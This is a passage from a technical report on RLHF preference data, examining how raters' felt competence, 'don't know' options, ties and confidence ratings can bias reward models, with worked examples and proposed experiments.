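That second condition is easy to violate. Suppose the patients who like terse answers also feel more confident about medicine, and 60% of them answer, compared with 22.5% of the other patients. The overall rate among patients is still 30%, but now 40% of the patients who answer favor the terse answer, and the weighted share is 52%. The developer couldn't detect the mistake from the ratings alone and would have to persuade some of the patients who abstained to answer.

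Removing raters for other reasons can matter just as much. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) excluded the raters whose answers were most inconsistent, which changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. There was a reason to exclude them, since an inconsistent answer may not express any preference. But if some groups answer inconsistently more often than others, excluding these raters also changes whose views the data represent.

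### Who says "don't know"

The patients in the example abstain because of how competent they feel. Survey researchers have done more than AI developers to study whether people with equal knowledge differ in this way, mostly by comparing men and women on financial questions.

In *Fearless Woman*, Bucher-Koenen, Alessie and colleagues (2021) asked 1,532 Dutch adults the same three questions twice, about six weeks apart, and offered "do not know" as an option only the first time. On a question about spreading investment risk, 54.7% of women and 30.1% of men first said they didn't know. Of those people, 68% of the women and 73% of the men answered correctly when they had to choose, which is better than guessing. Newcomers who saw only the second version did about equally well, so having seen the questions before doesn't explain the result.

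Among people who had answered correctly the first time, women also reported lower confidence than men in the second round on all three questions. In 2021, Bucher-Koenen and colleagues estimated that about a third of the gender gap in scores came from confidence and the rest from knowledge. The version published in 2025 puts confidence at about 30%. The 2021 estimate assumes that people of similar background who know more are no more confident than those who know less. That assumption is doubtful, so the exact share is uncertain.

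Tranfaglia, Lloro and Merry's *Question design and the gender gap in financial literacy* (2024) reports a similar experiment in the United States, in which nearly 12,000 people were randomly assigned questions either with or without a "don't know" option. With the option, 43.9% of men and 23.7% of women answered all three questions correctly. Without it, 63.1% of men and 50.8% of women did, so the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 12.

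Some of that improvement was luck. Tranfaglia and colleagues calculated how many people would have been right if those who said "don't know" had guessed at random. On a question about interest, 75% of men answered correctly and 16% said they didn't know. Random guessing would have raised the share of correct answers to 80%, but the share was 84% without the "don't know" option, so some of the men who said "don't know" knew something. On a question about inflation, guessing could explain nearly all of the men's improvement.

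Cziriak, Bucher-Koenen and Alessie (2024), in *Beyond Knowledge*, also found that the gender gap shrank substantially when people couldn't answer "do not know" or refuse to answer. *Cross-National Gender Gaps in Political Knowledge* reports that women choose "don't know" more often than men on political questions too, and that the gender gap is largest when researchers score that answer as wrong.

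*Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* (McMahon, McClain and colleagues, 2024) tests the role of felt competence more directly. The researchers gave two tests about autism to 396 school psychologists, audiologists and speech-language pathologists. Of the questions each person didn't get right, they calculated the share she had tried to answer rather than skipping or choosing "don't know". On one test, people who rated their own knowledge higher tried more often, even after the researchers accounted for profession, gender, degree and years of practice. On the other, self-rated knowledge made no clear difference, but people with more practical experience of autism tried more often. The tests differed in difficulty, and people may be more willing to guess when they have a 50% chance of being right than a 25% chance.

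The closest evidence from AI annotation is in *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to judge how offensive online comments were, and let them answer "I do not understand this message". Women chose this answer for 5% of comments and men for 3%. People over 50 chose it slightly more often than younger people. Rates were highest (6%) in North America, Oceania and Western Europe, and lowest (2%) in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere, the researchers' term for Chinese-speaking and neighboring countries.

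All the comments were in English, so if the option measured only understanding, North Americans should have needed it least. They may have been more willing to admit confusion. Davani and colleagues then removed these answers, as most projects would. The answers were too rare for their removal to have changed the overall results much, but most people feel able to say whether a comment is offensive. On a subject like investment risk, where over half of the women and under a third of the men said they didn't know, dropping those answers would noticeably lower the share of women in the data.

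### What forced choice does instead

Forced choice keeps all the patients in the data, but whether that helps depends on how they choose. In the drug example, 46 people would have abstained. If they choose according to their real preferences, the terse answer gets 40%, the correct share. If they all guess at random, it gets 52%, hardly better than the 53% with abstention. If some guess and the rest follow their preferences, the majority is still correct as long as fewer than about 85% of them guess. They might also judge by appearances. If all 46 pick the fuller answer because it looks more thorough, the terse answer gets 29%, and if they all pick the terse one because it sounds like a doctor, it gets 75%.

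Forced choice works well for people who have a preference and only feel unqualified to give it, but badly for people who have no basis for choosing. If the 60 raters who can't judge the tax pair must guess, and the other 40 split their ties evenly, ordinary training fits a difference of 0.55 instead of 2.

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) derived how much the difference shrinks when raters who see a tie have to choose at random. With the threshold of 1.1, a true difference of 2 shrinks to 1.61, and the reduction never exceeds 0.51, however far apart the answers are. They also proposed a correction that works backwards from the shrunken difference to the true one. On Anthropic's public comparisons, the best version of this correction raised a very small model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices from 53% to 60%. The correction assumes that raters who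 see a tie are equally likely to choose either answer, so it wouldn't remove the error of a rater who always picks the more fluent answer when in doubt.

Researchers in other fields disagree about whether to force an answer. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, studied experiments in which people compare two sights or sounds. They argue that people who have to guess do so with a bias, that forced answers mix this bias with what people perceived, and that letting people report indecision should separate the two. For knowledge tests, McMahon and colleagues recommend removing the "don't know" option, making everyone answer and asking how confident each person is. They argue that guesses add random error, while a "don't know" option adds systematic error that favors people willing to guess.

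Their argument depends on the guesses being random, which is more plausible for short true-or-false statements than for a comparison of two long answers, where raters can rely on length and tone. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite survey research finding that people make up opinions to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that the distribution of answers changes dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

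A developer could combine the two formats by asking every rater to choose and then asking whether the choice was a guess. This keeps the patient's real preference and marks the cook's tax answer as doubtful. But it relies on raters knowing when they are guessing, and the man who listens to finance podcasts would not mark his choices as guesses.

### How recent datasets handle ties

Recent datasets often include an option for ties but rarely one for "I cannot judge". Raters for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) could choose "about the same", the midpoint of a five-point scale. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), people chose the better of two actions in everyday situations and could answer "neutral", or "not applicable" if the description contained errors. They chose "neutral" in 7% of about 23,000 judgments. The researchers counted each "neutral" answer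 as half a vote for each action and discarded the few "not applicable" answers. A rater who didn't understand the situation would probably also have chosen "neutral", and that answer would have been counted as a tie.

Wang and colleagues did not let raters choose a tie, but averaging the ratings creates some ties. If two raters find one answer slightly better and the third finds the other slightly better, the average rounds to zero. The published data record the pair as equal, although none of the three raters thought so. Wang and colleagues did not use these pairs to train their reward models. Many developers also drop close pairs. Chen and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses in one stage of training.

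AI judges seem to label few comparisons as ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, GPT-4.1 labeled only 4.25% of the single-question votes as ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu used two AI models to look for ties in the same set of over 160,000 pairs, and one found 847 and the other 3,553. When AI judges replace people, the data may therefore resemble forced-choice data even if the instructions allow ties.

Several experiments have compared training with and without ties. Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains an AI system on comparisons without a separate reward model. For translation, they used an automatic score to pair each sentence's best and worst translations, then added pairs with nearly equal scores. Adding close pairs made ordinary DPO worse at both translation and summarization. Versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models could use the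 same pairs without getting worse. The close pairs also kept the trained system nearer to its starting version.

Liu, Ge and Zhu found that the advantage of a tie-aware version of DPO over the ordinary one grew with the share of tied pairs in the training data. The advantage was clear when all the pairs were ties, which is an unrealistic training condition. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model often gives tied videos quite different scores, and that a tie-aware version brings those scores closer together. *RENEW* (2026) reports less benefit from keeping ties. In simulated mazes and puzzles, counting tied pairs as half a win for each side made little consistent difference compared with dropping them.

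The ties in *RENEW* were exact, because a program had checked that both options contained the same amount of error. Chen and colleagues took theirs from automatic scores or from a model's own estimates, and Liu, Ge and Zhu took theirs from AI judges. So all three experiments cover answers that are close, or that a machine scored as close, but not ties from people like the cook, who couldn't tell which tax answer was right. To test the effect of those ties, a developer could give raters separate buttons for "equally good" and "cannot judge", then train one reward model with the "cannot judge" responses entered as ties and another with them left out.

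## Does the feedback express competence or values?

Even if a developer sets aside every "cannot judge" response, a reward model trained on the cook and raters like her might score hedged tax answers above specific ones. That could mean people want an AI system to be careful about tax, or that the raters felt they didn't know enough about tax to judge the answers.

The argument that felt competence is responsible has three premises:

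1. Felt competence changes what people choose while the probabilities they judge and the outcomes they face stay the same.
2. Comparing two AI outputs is enough like those choices for the same thing to happen.
3. A standard reward model has no term for felt competence, so whatever it does to the comparisons ends up in the reward.

If all three premises are true, the learned reward partly reflects how competent the raters felt. The betting experiments support the first, but they give stronger evidence that people avoid subjects they feel ignorant about than that they favor subjects they feel they know.

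### How felt competence would enter the reward

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how a rater's temporary state could affect a reward model. They had stress in mind and offer a hypothesis without data, but their formula works equally well for felt competence. In each state s, a rater scores the answers differently, and the share of choices that go to A is the average over all the states in the pool:

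P(A over B) = average over s of σ(r_s(A) − r_s(B))

The reward model then fits one difference in reward to that average. If most of the states bias raters in the same direction, the error is systematic and more data doesn't help.

In the earlier example, the cook picked the specific answer 82% of the time in cooking and 27% of the time in tax, though her values and beliefs were the same in both. Suppose 30 of every 100 raters feel as competent in tax as she does in cooking, and the other 70 feel as she does in tax. The specific tax answer then gets 43% of the choices, and the fitted difference is −0.27, although the difference in expected value is +1.

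A reward model's input includes the prompt, so it can learn to favor hedged answers about tax and firm answers about recipes, which would reproduce the effect of raters' felt competence in each domain. But a developer who saw this pattern couldn't assume that felt competence had caused it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that people may prefer cautious answers where safety is at stake and dislike them in casual conversation.

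Ordinary checks would probably miss the problem. Developers often test a reward model on comparisons they held back from training. If the same raters supplied those comparisons, a model that has learned their caution will do better on the test. When Wu (2026) randomly reversed 10% of the labels in Anthropic's public comparisons in *Aligning to Illusions*, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Pairs with small gaps are close calls, which felt competence would probably change most often.

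### Is rating like betting?

The weakest premise is that comparing AI outputs resembles betting. Unlike a bettor, a rater usually doesn't win or lose depending on what is true. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people earned $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, whichever answers they chose. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six raters were told to judge which coding answer better suited a described user, and not to use correctness as the criterion.

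The betting experiments give conflicting results on how much real stakes matter. Heath and Tversky found an even stronger link between confidence and betting among unpaid students than among paid ones, but Abdellaoui and colleagues found that only students who might play for real treated everyday events differently from known odds. Even the unpaid students in both studies imagined winning a prize, which nobody asks raters to do.

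Blame may carry over to rating better than money does. Heath and Tversky thought that credit and blame largely explained their results, and raters face a kind of blame. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) quotes instructions that "submissions lacking sufficient detail or care cannot be accepted". De Langis and colleagues admitted only people with an approval rating of at least 95% on the recruitment platform, so a rejection can keep a rater from getting future work. These penalties are for carelessness, though, and a careful rater can still choose a false answer. An audit that compared the cook's choices with a tax adviser's would be more like a bet, because the auditor could mark her wrong for endorsing a deduction that doesn't exist. She would be harder to fault for choosing a hedged answer.

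A rater also compares two answers to the same question. Heath and Tversky's students ranked a football bet against an election bet, but the cook never has to choose between a recipe and a tax answer. Suppose she sees two contradictory tax answers, stated equally firmly, and thinks one is 70% likely to be right and the other 30%. Low felt competence may reduce the weight she gives both chances, but she will still prefer the likelier answer. It can reverse her choice only if one answer relies more than the other on a tax rule she is unsure of, as when a specific answer is paired with a hedged one. Nobody seems to have counted how many comparisons in real training data are of this kind.

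Raters also often don't finish reading the answers they compare, whereas bettors know the terms of the bet. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so people had to move the mouse over it to read it, and recorded what they uncovered. People skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. A rater who misses a closing sentence about which rooms qualify for the deduction may look bolder than she is.

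The same recordings offer some evidence about how raters decide. People who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. De Langis and colleagues interpret going back and forth as indecision. The cook might do it because she can't tell which tax rule is right, or because one recipe is quicker and the other tastes better. The study reports no measure of what people knew or how competent they felt, so the recordings can't distinguish between these causes.

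No published experiment appears to have changed how competent reward-model raters feel to see whether their comparisons change. The closest evidence comes from *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), in which 25 people, ten of them psychologists or communication experts, labeled AI-written dialogues for signs of social influence. Each person labeled the same 30 dialogues before and after working through about 175 others. By the end they felt significantly more competent and more confident. The experts also listed more consequences of giving in to the influence, an average of 3.27 per dialogue, up from 2.28, while the others hardly changed.

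Their descriptions also became more tentative. The second version presented a consequence as less certain than the first in 335 cases, and as more certain in only 74. They felt more competent but wrote more cautiously, the opposite of what the cook's example suggests. But practice had probably taught them something too, and they were describing dialogues rather than choosing between answers. The analogy with betting is most plausible when a rater compares a firm answer with a hedged one and expects someone to check her choice, but it is untested even there.

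### Comparisons without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues question the assumption, made so far in this report, that raters have preferences that felt competence could distort. They separate genuine preferences from three other kinds of answer: those people construct on the spot, those with no preference behind them ("non-attitudes"), and artifacts of problems such as misreading the task.

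Researchers look for the difference by checking whether a person answers consistently. They can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two options, or ask about related items. For two-way choices, the simplest measure is the share of repeated items on which a rater gives the same answer both times. A rater who scores near 50% is no more consistent than someone choosing at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied these ideas to two public datasets. In PRISM, where people score an AI system's replies out of 100, they found 44 cases in which someone's scores for identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These labels depend on the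 researchers' judgment of what people can plausibly have preferences about. The researchers looked only at inconsistent answers, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people may lack the expertise to judge such technical material.

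PluriHarms also calculates an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. If the variance is 200 within the theme and 800 for random sets, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests a fairly settled view of privacy. A ratio near 1 suggests the theme makes no difference to the person's ratings. Most people averaged below 1, so their ratings were not simply random.

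The less consistent half of the raters judged the requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so we shouldn't treat inconsistency as noise that cancels out. But the measure doesn't distinguish competence from values. Demographic and psychological traits predicted very little of the inconsistency, and the researchers tested neither expertise nor felt competence. A rater can also be consistently wrong, like the podcast listener.

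Asking raters for their reasons may not help either. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and then explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. A person who had rejected an answer describing Lucifer as a planet then praised it as "specific and accurate". The experiment suggests that the cook could give a convincing reason for hedging that had little to do with why she chose it. It doesn't show that people would choose differently if they saw the pair again, because the explanation page displayed only one answer.

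### When caution is itself a value

If the cook chose the hedged tax answer because she wants advice to be careful when she can't check it, her choice does express something she values. This is a problem for the provisional definition of values as how good she would consider each outcome if she knew the relevant facts. Once she knows the facts, she has no uncertainty to be cautious about, so the definition excludes this kind of caution.

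Some people seem to want to avoid uncertainty for its own sake. In *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022) gave 708 Americans a choice between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds that always offered a better chance of winning. Fifty-five percent preferred the known odds, and the researchers found that misunderstanding was not the main reason.

Chen and Schonger, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, reach a different conclusion. They point out that in most such experiments somebody else knows the odds, and it is sensible to avoid a bet when the other side may know more. When they arranged for nobody to know more than the person betting, people preferred the unknown odds. If they are right, the cook's caution may be a habit that protects her from better-informed opponents, even though the tax advisers who know more than she does aren't betting against her.

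Even if the cook's caution is a real value, it may not justify the behavior her choice trains. If she thinks an adviser should hedge when unsure, that is a reason for the AI system to hedge when it doesn't know the rule, but not when only she doesn't know it. Her choice would train it to hedge even then. She might also want caution because the freelancer can't check the advice, which is a reason to hedge whatever the system knows. The definition of values should therefore include how a rater wants an adviser to act when the adviser or the user is uncertain, but not the rater's own uncertainty.

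Avoiding blame is similar. A rater who picks the hedged answer to protect her approval rating is acting on something she cares about, but that concern is about her job, and her choice doesn't benefit the freelancer.

Another weakness of the definition is that learning can change what people like as well as what they know. After ten years of practice, a tax adviser might come to like exact wording that the cook would find tiresome. In *ExPerT* (2026), most participants preferred answers adjusted to their own level of expertise. So an expert and a beginner can want different answers to the same question without either being mistaken.

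So there may be no single answer to what the cook would want if she knew more. She might want one thing after reading the rule and another after ten years as a tax adviser. Reading the rule is the smaller change and the better guide for judging a particular comparison, because it corrects the belief her choice depended on and probably leaves her tastes as they were.

### What uncertain decisions can reveal

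Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show that learning only from people who know the facts can throw away useful information, even if ignorance distorts choices. Their example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. When she is unsure of the diagnosis, her decisions show how she weighs missing a heart attack against treating someone unnecessarily. If she knew the diagnosis for certain, her decisions wouldn't show this, because she would treat exactly those patients who were having a heart attack, however she weighed the two mistakes.

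They describe the doctor's preferences with one number, c, between 0 and 1. It is the cost of treating someone who is not having a heart attack, on a scale where the cost of missing a heart attack is 1 − c. A doctor who minimizes expected cost treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so a learner can find c by looking for the probability at which her decisions switch. To estimate c within ε, with a chance of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to observe m decisions, where

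m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

Here p_c measures how often cases fall close to the switching point. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If every case is certain, p_c is 0, and c can't be found this precisely however many decisions are observed.

The same method could apply to the cook. In the earlier example, a specific answer was worth 100 if right and 0 if wrong, and a hedged answer was worth 60. A wrong specific answer is therefore worth 60 less than a hedged one, and a right specific answer is worth 40 more, so c is 0.6. If she were told which answer is right, her choices would show that she prefers true answers to hedged ones and hedged ones to false ones, but not by how much.

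The method makes strong assumptions: the person and the learner both know how likely each decision is to be correct given the available information, the person minimizes expected cost, and a correct decision is always better than a mistake. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some imperfect decision-makers, such as a doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but leave the case of people who weight probabilities unevenly to future work.

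The cook is one of those people. Suppose she underweights any middling probability in tax by 0.2. She then chooses the specific answer only when she thinks it at least 80% likely to be right, so the learner estimates c as 0.8. That estimate implies that she considers a wrong specific answer four times as bad as needless hedging, when she actually considers it one and a half times as bad. We can infer a rater's values from uncertain decisions only if we also know how she weights probabilities in that domain.

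### Separating error from disagreement

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest using the type of task to decide whether raters disagree because some of them are wrong or because they want different things. If people disagree about how often a name appears in a document, someone has made a mistake. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, the disagreement may reflect their beliefs and experience, and developers should keep it. But a rater comparing two answers to a tax question can be judging both whether the answers state the rule correctly and which tone is better, which is a matter of taste, and the rater records only one choice.

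In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) try to separate competence from values statistically. Their model assumes that each group of raters has one correct label for each item, which may differ from other groups' labels. Each rater either gives her group's label or ignores the item and answers by habit. If she pays attention 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of two labels at random, she gives her group's label 90% of the time. The model estimates both the groups' labels and each rater's reliability.

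In simulations with 150 raters, two groups and five labels per item, the model's estimates of reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. An older model that assumed one correct label for everyone had a correlation of only 0.58, partly because it counted the smaller group's opinions as errors. Recovering a small group's opinions still takes a lot of data. When the smaller group made up 30% of the raters, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy, but when it made up 10%, even 15 labels were too few.

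The researchers then used real ratings grouped by gender, age, race or education. Training on NUTMEG's labels improved predictions of how each group would rate politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

When the clinicians and patients wanted different answers about a drug, NUTMEG could preserve the patients' opinion instead of treating it as a mistake. It would not help with the tax pair, because if most lay raters choose a fluent but false answer, the model will record that answer as the correct label for lay people.

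Comparing lay raters with experts also requires finding real experts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who reported expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students with expertise in English were right 80.8% of the time. The study suggests the recruitment platform had not made clear what kind of expertise it meant.

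### Tests that could tell them apart

The most direct test is to tell raters the tax rule and repeat the comparison. A developer could show half of them a short, verified statement of the rule and the other half an irrelevant statement of the same length. If many more raters in the informed half switch to the specific answer, ignorance explains their first choices. If the informed raters keep the hedged answer, they probably value the hedging. If both halves switch equally often, many raters may have had no settled preference.

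Information changes what raters believe as well as how competent they feel, so this test can't isolate a competence effect. An experimenter could isolate it by randomly assigning raters an easy or a hard tax quiz that contains nothing relevant to the comparisons that follow. If the hard quiz lowers felt competence and makes raters choose hedged answers more often, while their judged probabilities stay the same, the effect found in bets also occurs in comparisons. If the quiz changes how competent raters feel but not what they choose, the analogy with betting fails for these raters. The experimenter could also tell half of each group that an expert will check their choices. If the effect appears only in that half, fear of blame is the likely cause.

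To test whether people simply want more caution about tax, an experimenter could change the domain while holding outcomes fixed. The experimenter would match cooking and tax pairs so that raters have the same amount to gain or lose in both domains and judge the specific answer equally likely to be right. One group of raters would feel competent in cooking but not in tax, and the other group the reverse.

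| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each group hedges more in the domain where it feels weak | Felt competence |
| Both groups hedge more on tax, by the same amount | They value caution more in tax |
| One group hedges more in both domains | The groups differ in values or in their general attitude to risk |
| Neither group hedges more in either domain | No sign of either effect |

People like the bookkeeper, who knows tax well but doesn't feel that she does, would be especially useful. If she hedges on tax as much as the cook does, felt competence explains the caution better than expertise does.

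Another test is to ask raters about their beliefs and values separately. They would say how likely the specific answer is to be right, how good it would be for the user if it were right or wrong, and how good the hedged answer would be. Suppose a cook gives the specific answer a 70% chance of being right and rates it 100 if right and 0 if wrong, and rates the hedged answer 60. The specific answer has an expected value of 70, so she should choose it. If she chooses the hedged one, her stated beliefs and values don't explain her choice. Felt competence might explain it, but she may also have overstated the 70%.

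The experimenter could rule that out by adapting Heath and Tversky's paired tickets. She could write two equally firm answers, one saying that the freelancer can deduct part of his rent and the other that he can't, and have different raters score each from 0 to 100 for how good it would be to give him that answer. If both groups hold similar beliefs, a misjudged probability would cancel out in the average of the two scores, as with the tickets, so it couldn't explain why the tax answers averaged lower than a matching pair of cooking answers. A general dislike of firm statements about tax still could, so she would need to repeat the test with people who feel competent in tax but not in cooking.

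## Confidence ratings and how to calibrate them

If raters said how sure they were, a developer could treat the cook's confident judgment about a braise differently from her guess about tax. Many datasets already include something similar, usually a grade such as "slightly better" or "much better". To use these ratings in training, a developer needs to know what raters mean by each one and how often they are right when they give it.

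### Three things a rating may record

A confidence rating may reflect how likely the rater thinks their judgment is to be correct, how large they think the difference in quality is, or how competent they feel in the subject generally.

Suppose the cook is certain that one braising recipe is better than another, but only by 1 point. She also compares two tax answers that state opposite rules. She knows the right answer is 5 points better than the wrong one, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that the first is right. She therefore expects the first answer to be better by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 point. "Slightly better" is a reasonable grade for both pairs, although she is sure the recipes differ slightly and doesn't know which tax answer is much better. If a tax adviser told her the rule, she would change her tax grade to "much better" for whichever answer was right and keep her braising grade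 the same.

Felt competence can also affect grades across a whole subject. A rater who listens to finance podcasts might choose "much better" for most pairs of responses about tax simply because he feels he knows the subject.

Instructions to raters often define the grades by how much better one answer is than the other. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told raters to choose "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. The cook can't follow this instruction for the tax pair, because she knows that one answer contains a major mistake but not which one.

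Other projects combine several meanings in one scale. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had 31 people compare pairs of AI-generated music clips, choose which clip followed the prompt better and which sounded better, and rate their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. For following the prompt, a 5 meant that one clip clearly met the main requirements and the other failed, while for musical quality the score recorded the perceived "quality gap". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use a scale whose middle grade can mean either that the answers are about equal or that the rater is unsure.

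Even an accurate report of confidence leaves out how much is at stake. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) proves that people can be more confident and choose more consistently in one situation than in another, yet end up with worse results. For example, a rater who judges nine pairs of nearly identical recipes correctly but endorses one ruinous tax answer is right 90% of the time. A rater who gets two of the recipe pairs wrong and the tax pair right is right only 80% of the time but does less harm. Greater confidence is sure to mean better results if every correct answer is worth the same, as in a quiz, or if the information people receive meets certain conditions.

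### What ratings predict

One simple way to check confidence ratings is to see whether raters stick to their firmer judgments when asked again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten of these people came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

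| First rating | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Firmer ratings were more stable, as expected, but with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance. If raters chose independently each time and there were no ties, 68% agreement would mean they picked their usual answer about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. They judged answers to their own questions, so nobody was better placed to say which answer they preferred. Even so, about a quarter of the "much better" ratings were unstable. The researchers tested their reward models only on pairs rated "much better", because the "slightly better" ratings were too inconsistent.

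Ma and colleagues' confidence data suggest something similar. Average confidence was 3.67 for following the prompt and 3.73 for musical quality when a rater preferred the same clip on both questions, but 3.17 and 3.31 when the two preferences conflicted. Raters were supposed to judge the two questions separately, so a clip's sound should not have affected how sure they were that it followed the prompt. They may have been less sure because the conflict bothered them, or because the clips were more evenly matched in those cases.

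In the same dataset, raters were slightly more confident about musical quality than about how well the music followed the prompt, and pairs of raters also agreed on quality slightly more often (72% compared with 69%). Ma and colleagues suggest that judging musical quality is more intuitive and takes less specialized knowledge. This rough comparison fits the idea that people are less confident where they know less, but the study didn't compare experts with beginners.

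Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) ran a larger test on HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They held out one rater's judgment of a pair and, where the others all favored the same answer, checked whether the held-out rater agreed. On a scale where 1 is "slightly better" and 3 is "much better", the held-out rater agreed 96% of the time when the others' ratings averaged 1.5 or less, and every time when they averaged more.

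We can learn little about raters from this perfect agreement, because it follows from how Wang and colleagues filtered the data. They had already discarded pairs whose ratings were more than two points apart. If the other raters' average is above 1.5, at least one of them gave a 2 or a 3. A rater who favored the other answer would have given −1 or lower, at least three points away, so the pair would have been discarded. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their test doesn't show that ratings are calibrated and can't distinguish a larger difference in quality from a clearer one.

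Raters also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored the aesthetic quality of individual items from 1 to 5. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, and another did so in 81%. If raters have similar habits when they report confidence, two equally confident raters may choose different labels, such as "much better" and "slightly better".

*ResponseRank* (2025) proposes using only the order of each rater's own judgments, from weakest to strongest, which avoids comparing different raters' scales. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces the scale with a question about which of two preferences is stronger. Neither method would help if a cook consistently gives firmer ratings on cooking questions than on tax questions. Her cooking judgments would rank as stronger than her tax judgments even if the differences in quality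 were the same.

No published study seems to report how often reward-model raters are right at each level of stated confidence, broken down by domain or expertise. The closest evidence comes from the face-matching study, where confidence was a better indicator of accuracy among more able participants, so the same correction may not suit both experts and beginners.

### How ratings enter training

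A developer can turn a rating into a soft label, z, which is a probability that answer A is better. With d for the reward difference r_A − r_B, the training loss for the pair is

L = −z · log σ(d) − (1 − z) · log σ(−d)

An ordinary label is the special case where the soft label z is 1 or 0. If z is 1, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap d grows, however small the real difference is. If z is between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest where σ(d) = z, which means d = ln(z/(1 − z)). The loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10 for a soft label of 0.75, and at 2.94 for 0.95. Afsharrad and colleagues cite a project by Gunter and colleagues that assigned 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 to its four grades.

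Another method subtracts a margin, m, from d, so the loss for a pair in which the rater chose A becomes −log σ(d − m). The model then has to score A higher by more than m before the loss becomes small. Meta tried margins from 0 to 3 for Llama 2. According to Lambert's textbook, Meta dropped the margins for Llama 3 because they helped less as models grew.

HelpSteer2 proposed a third method, which multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight, such as 3 for "much better", 2 for "better" and 1 for "slightly better".

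These methods can give very different results. Suppose three raters find tax answer A slightly better, and the podcast listener finds B much better.

| Method | Values for "slightly" and "much" | Fitted difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | none | 1.10 |
| Soft labels | 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Weights | 1 and 3 | 0 |
| Margins | 1 and 3 | 1.71 |

If confidence ratings are used as weights, the one confident rater cancels out the three hesitant ones. That would be sensible if confident raters knew the rule, but this rater only feels that he knows it. Using the ratings as margins favors the majority, because the loss from a single dissenter grows only in proportion to the gap, however strong his rating. Margins make sense if the ratings measure how much better one response is than the other. If the ratings are probabilities, soft labels make sense.

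Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, worked out when soft labels are justified. They assume that the labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers answer A. If 80% prefer A, for example, 60% of the labels could be 1 (A is better) and 40% could be 0.5 (the answers are the same), since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Under this assumption, they prove that graded labels leave a reward model less room to fit noise than two-way labels do. They suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer.

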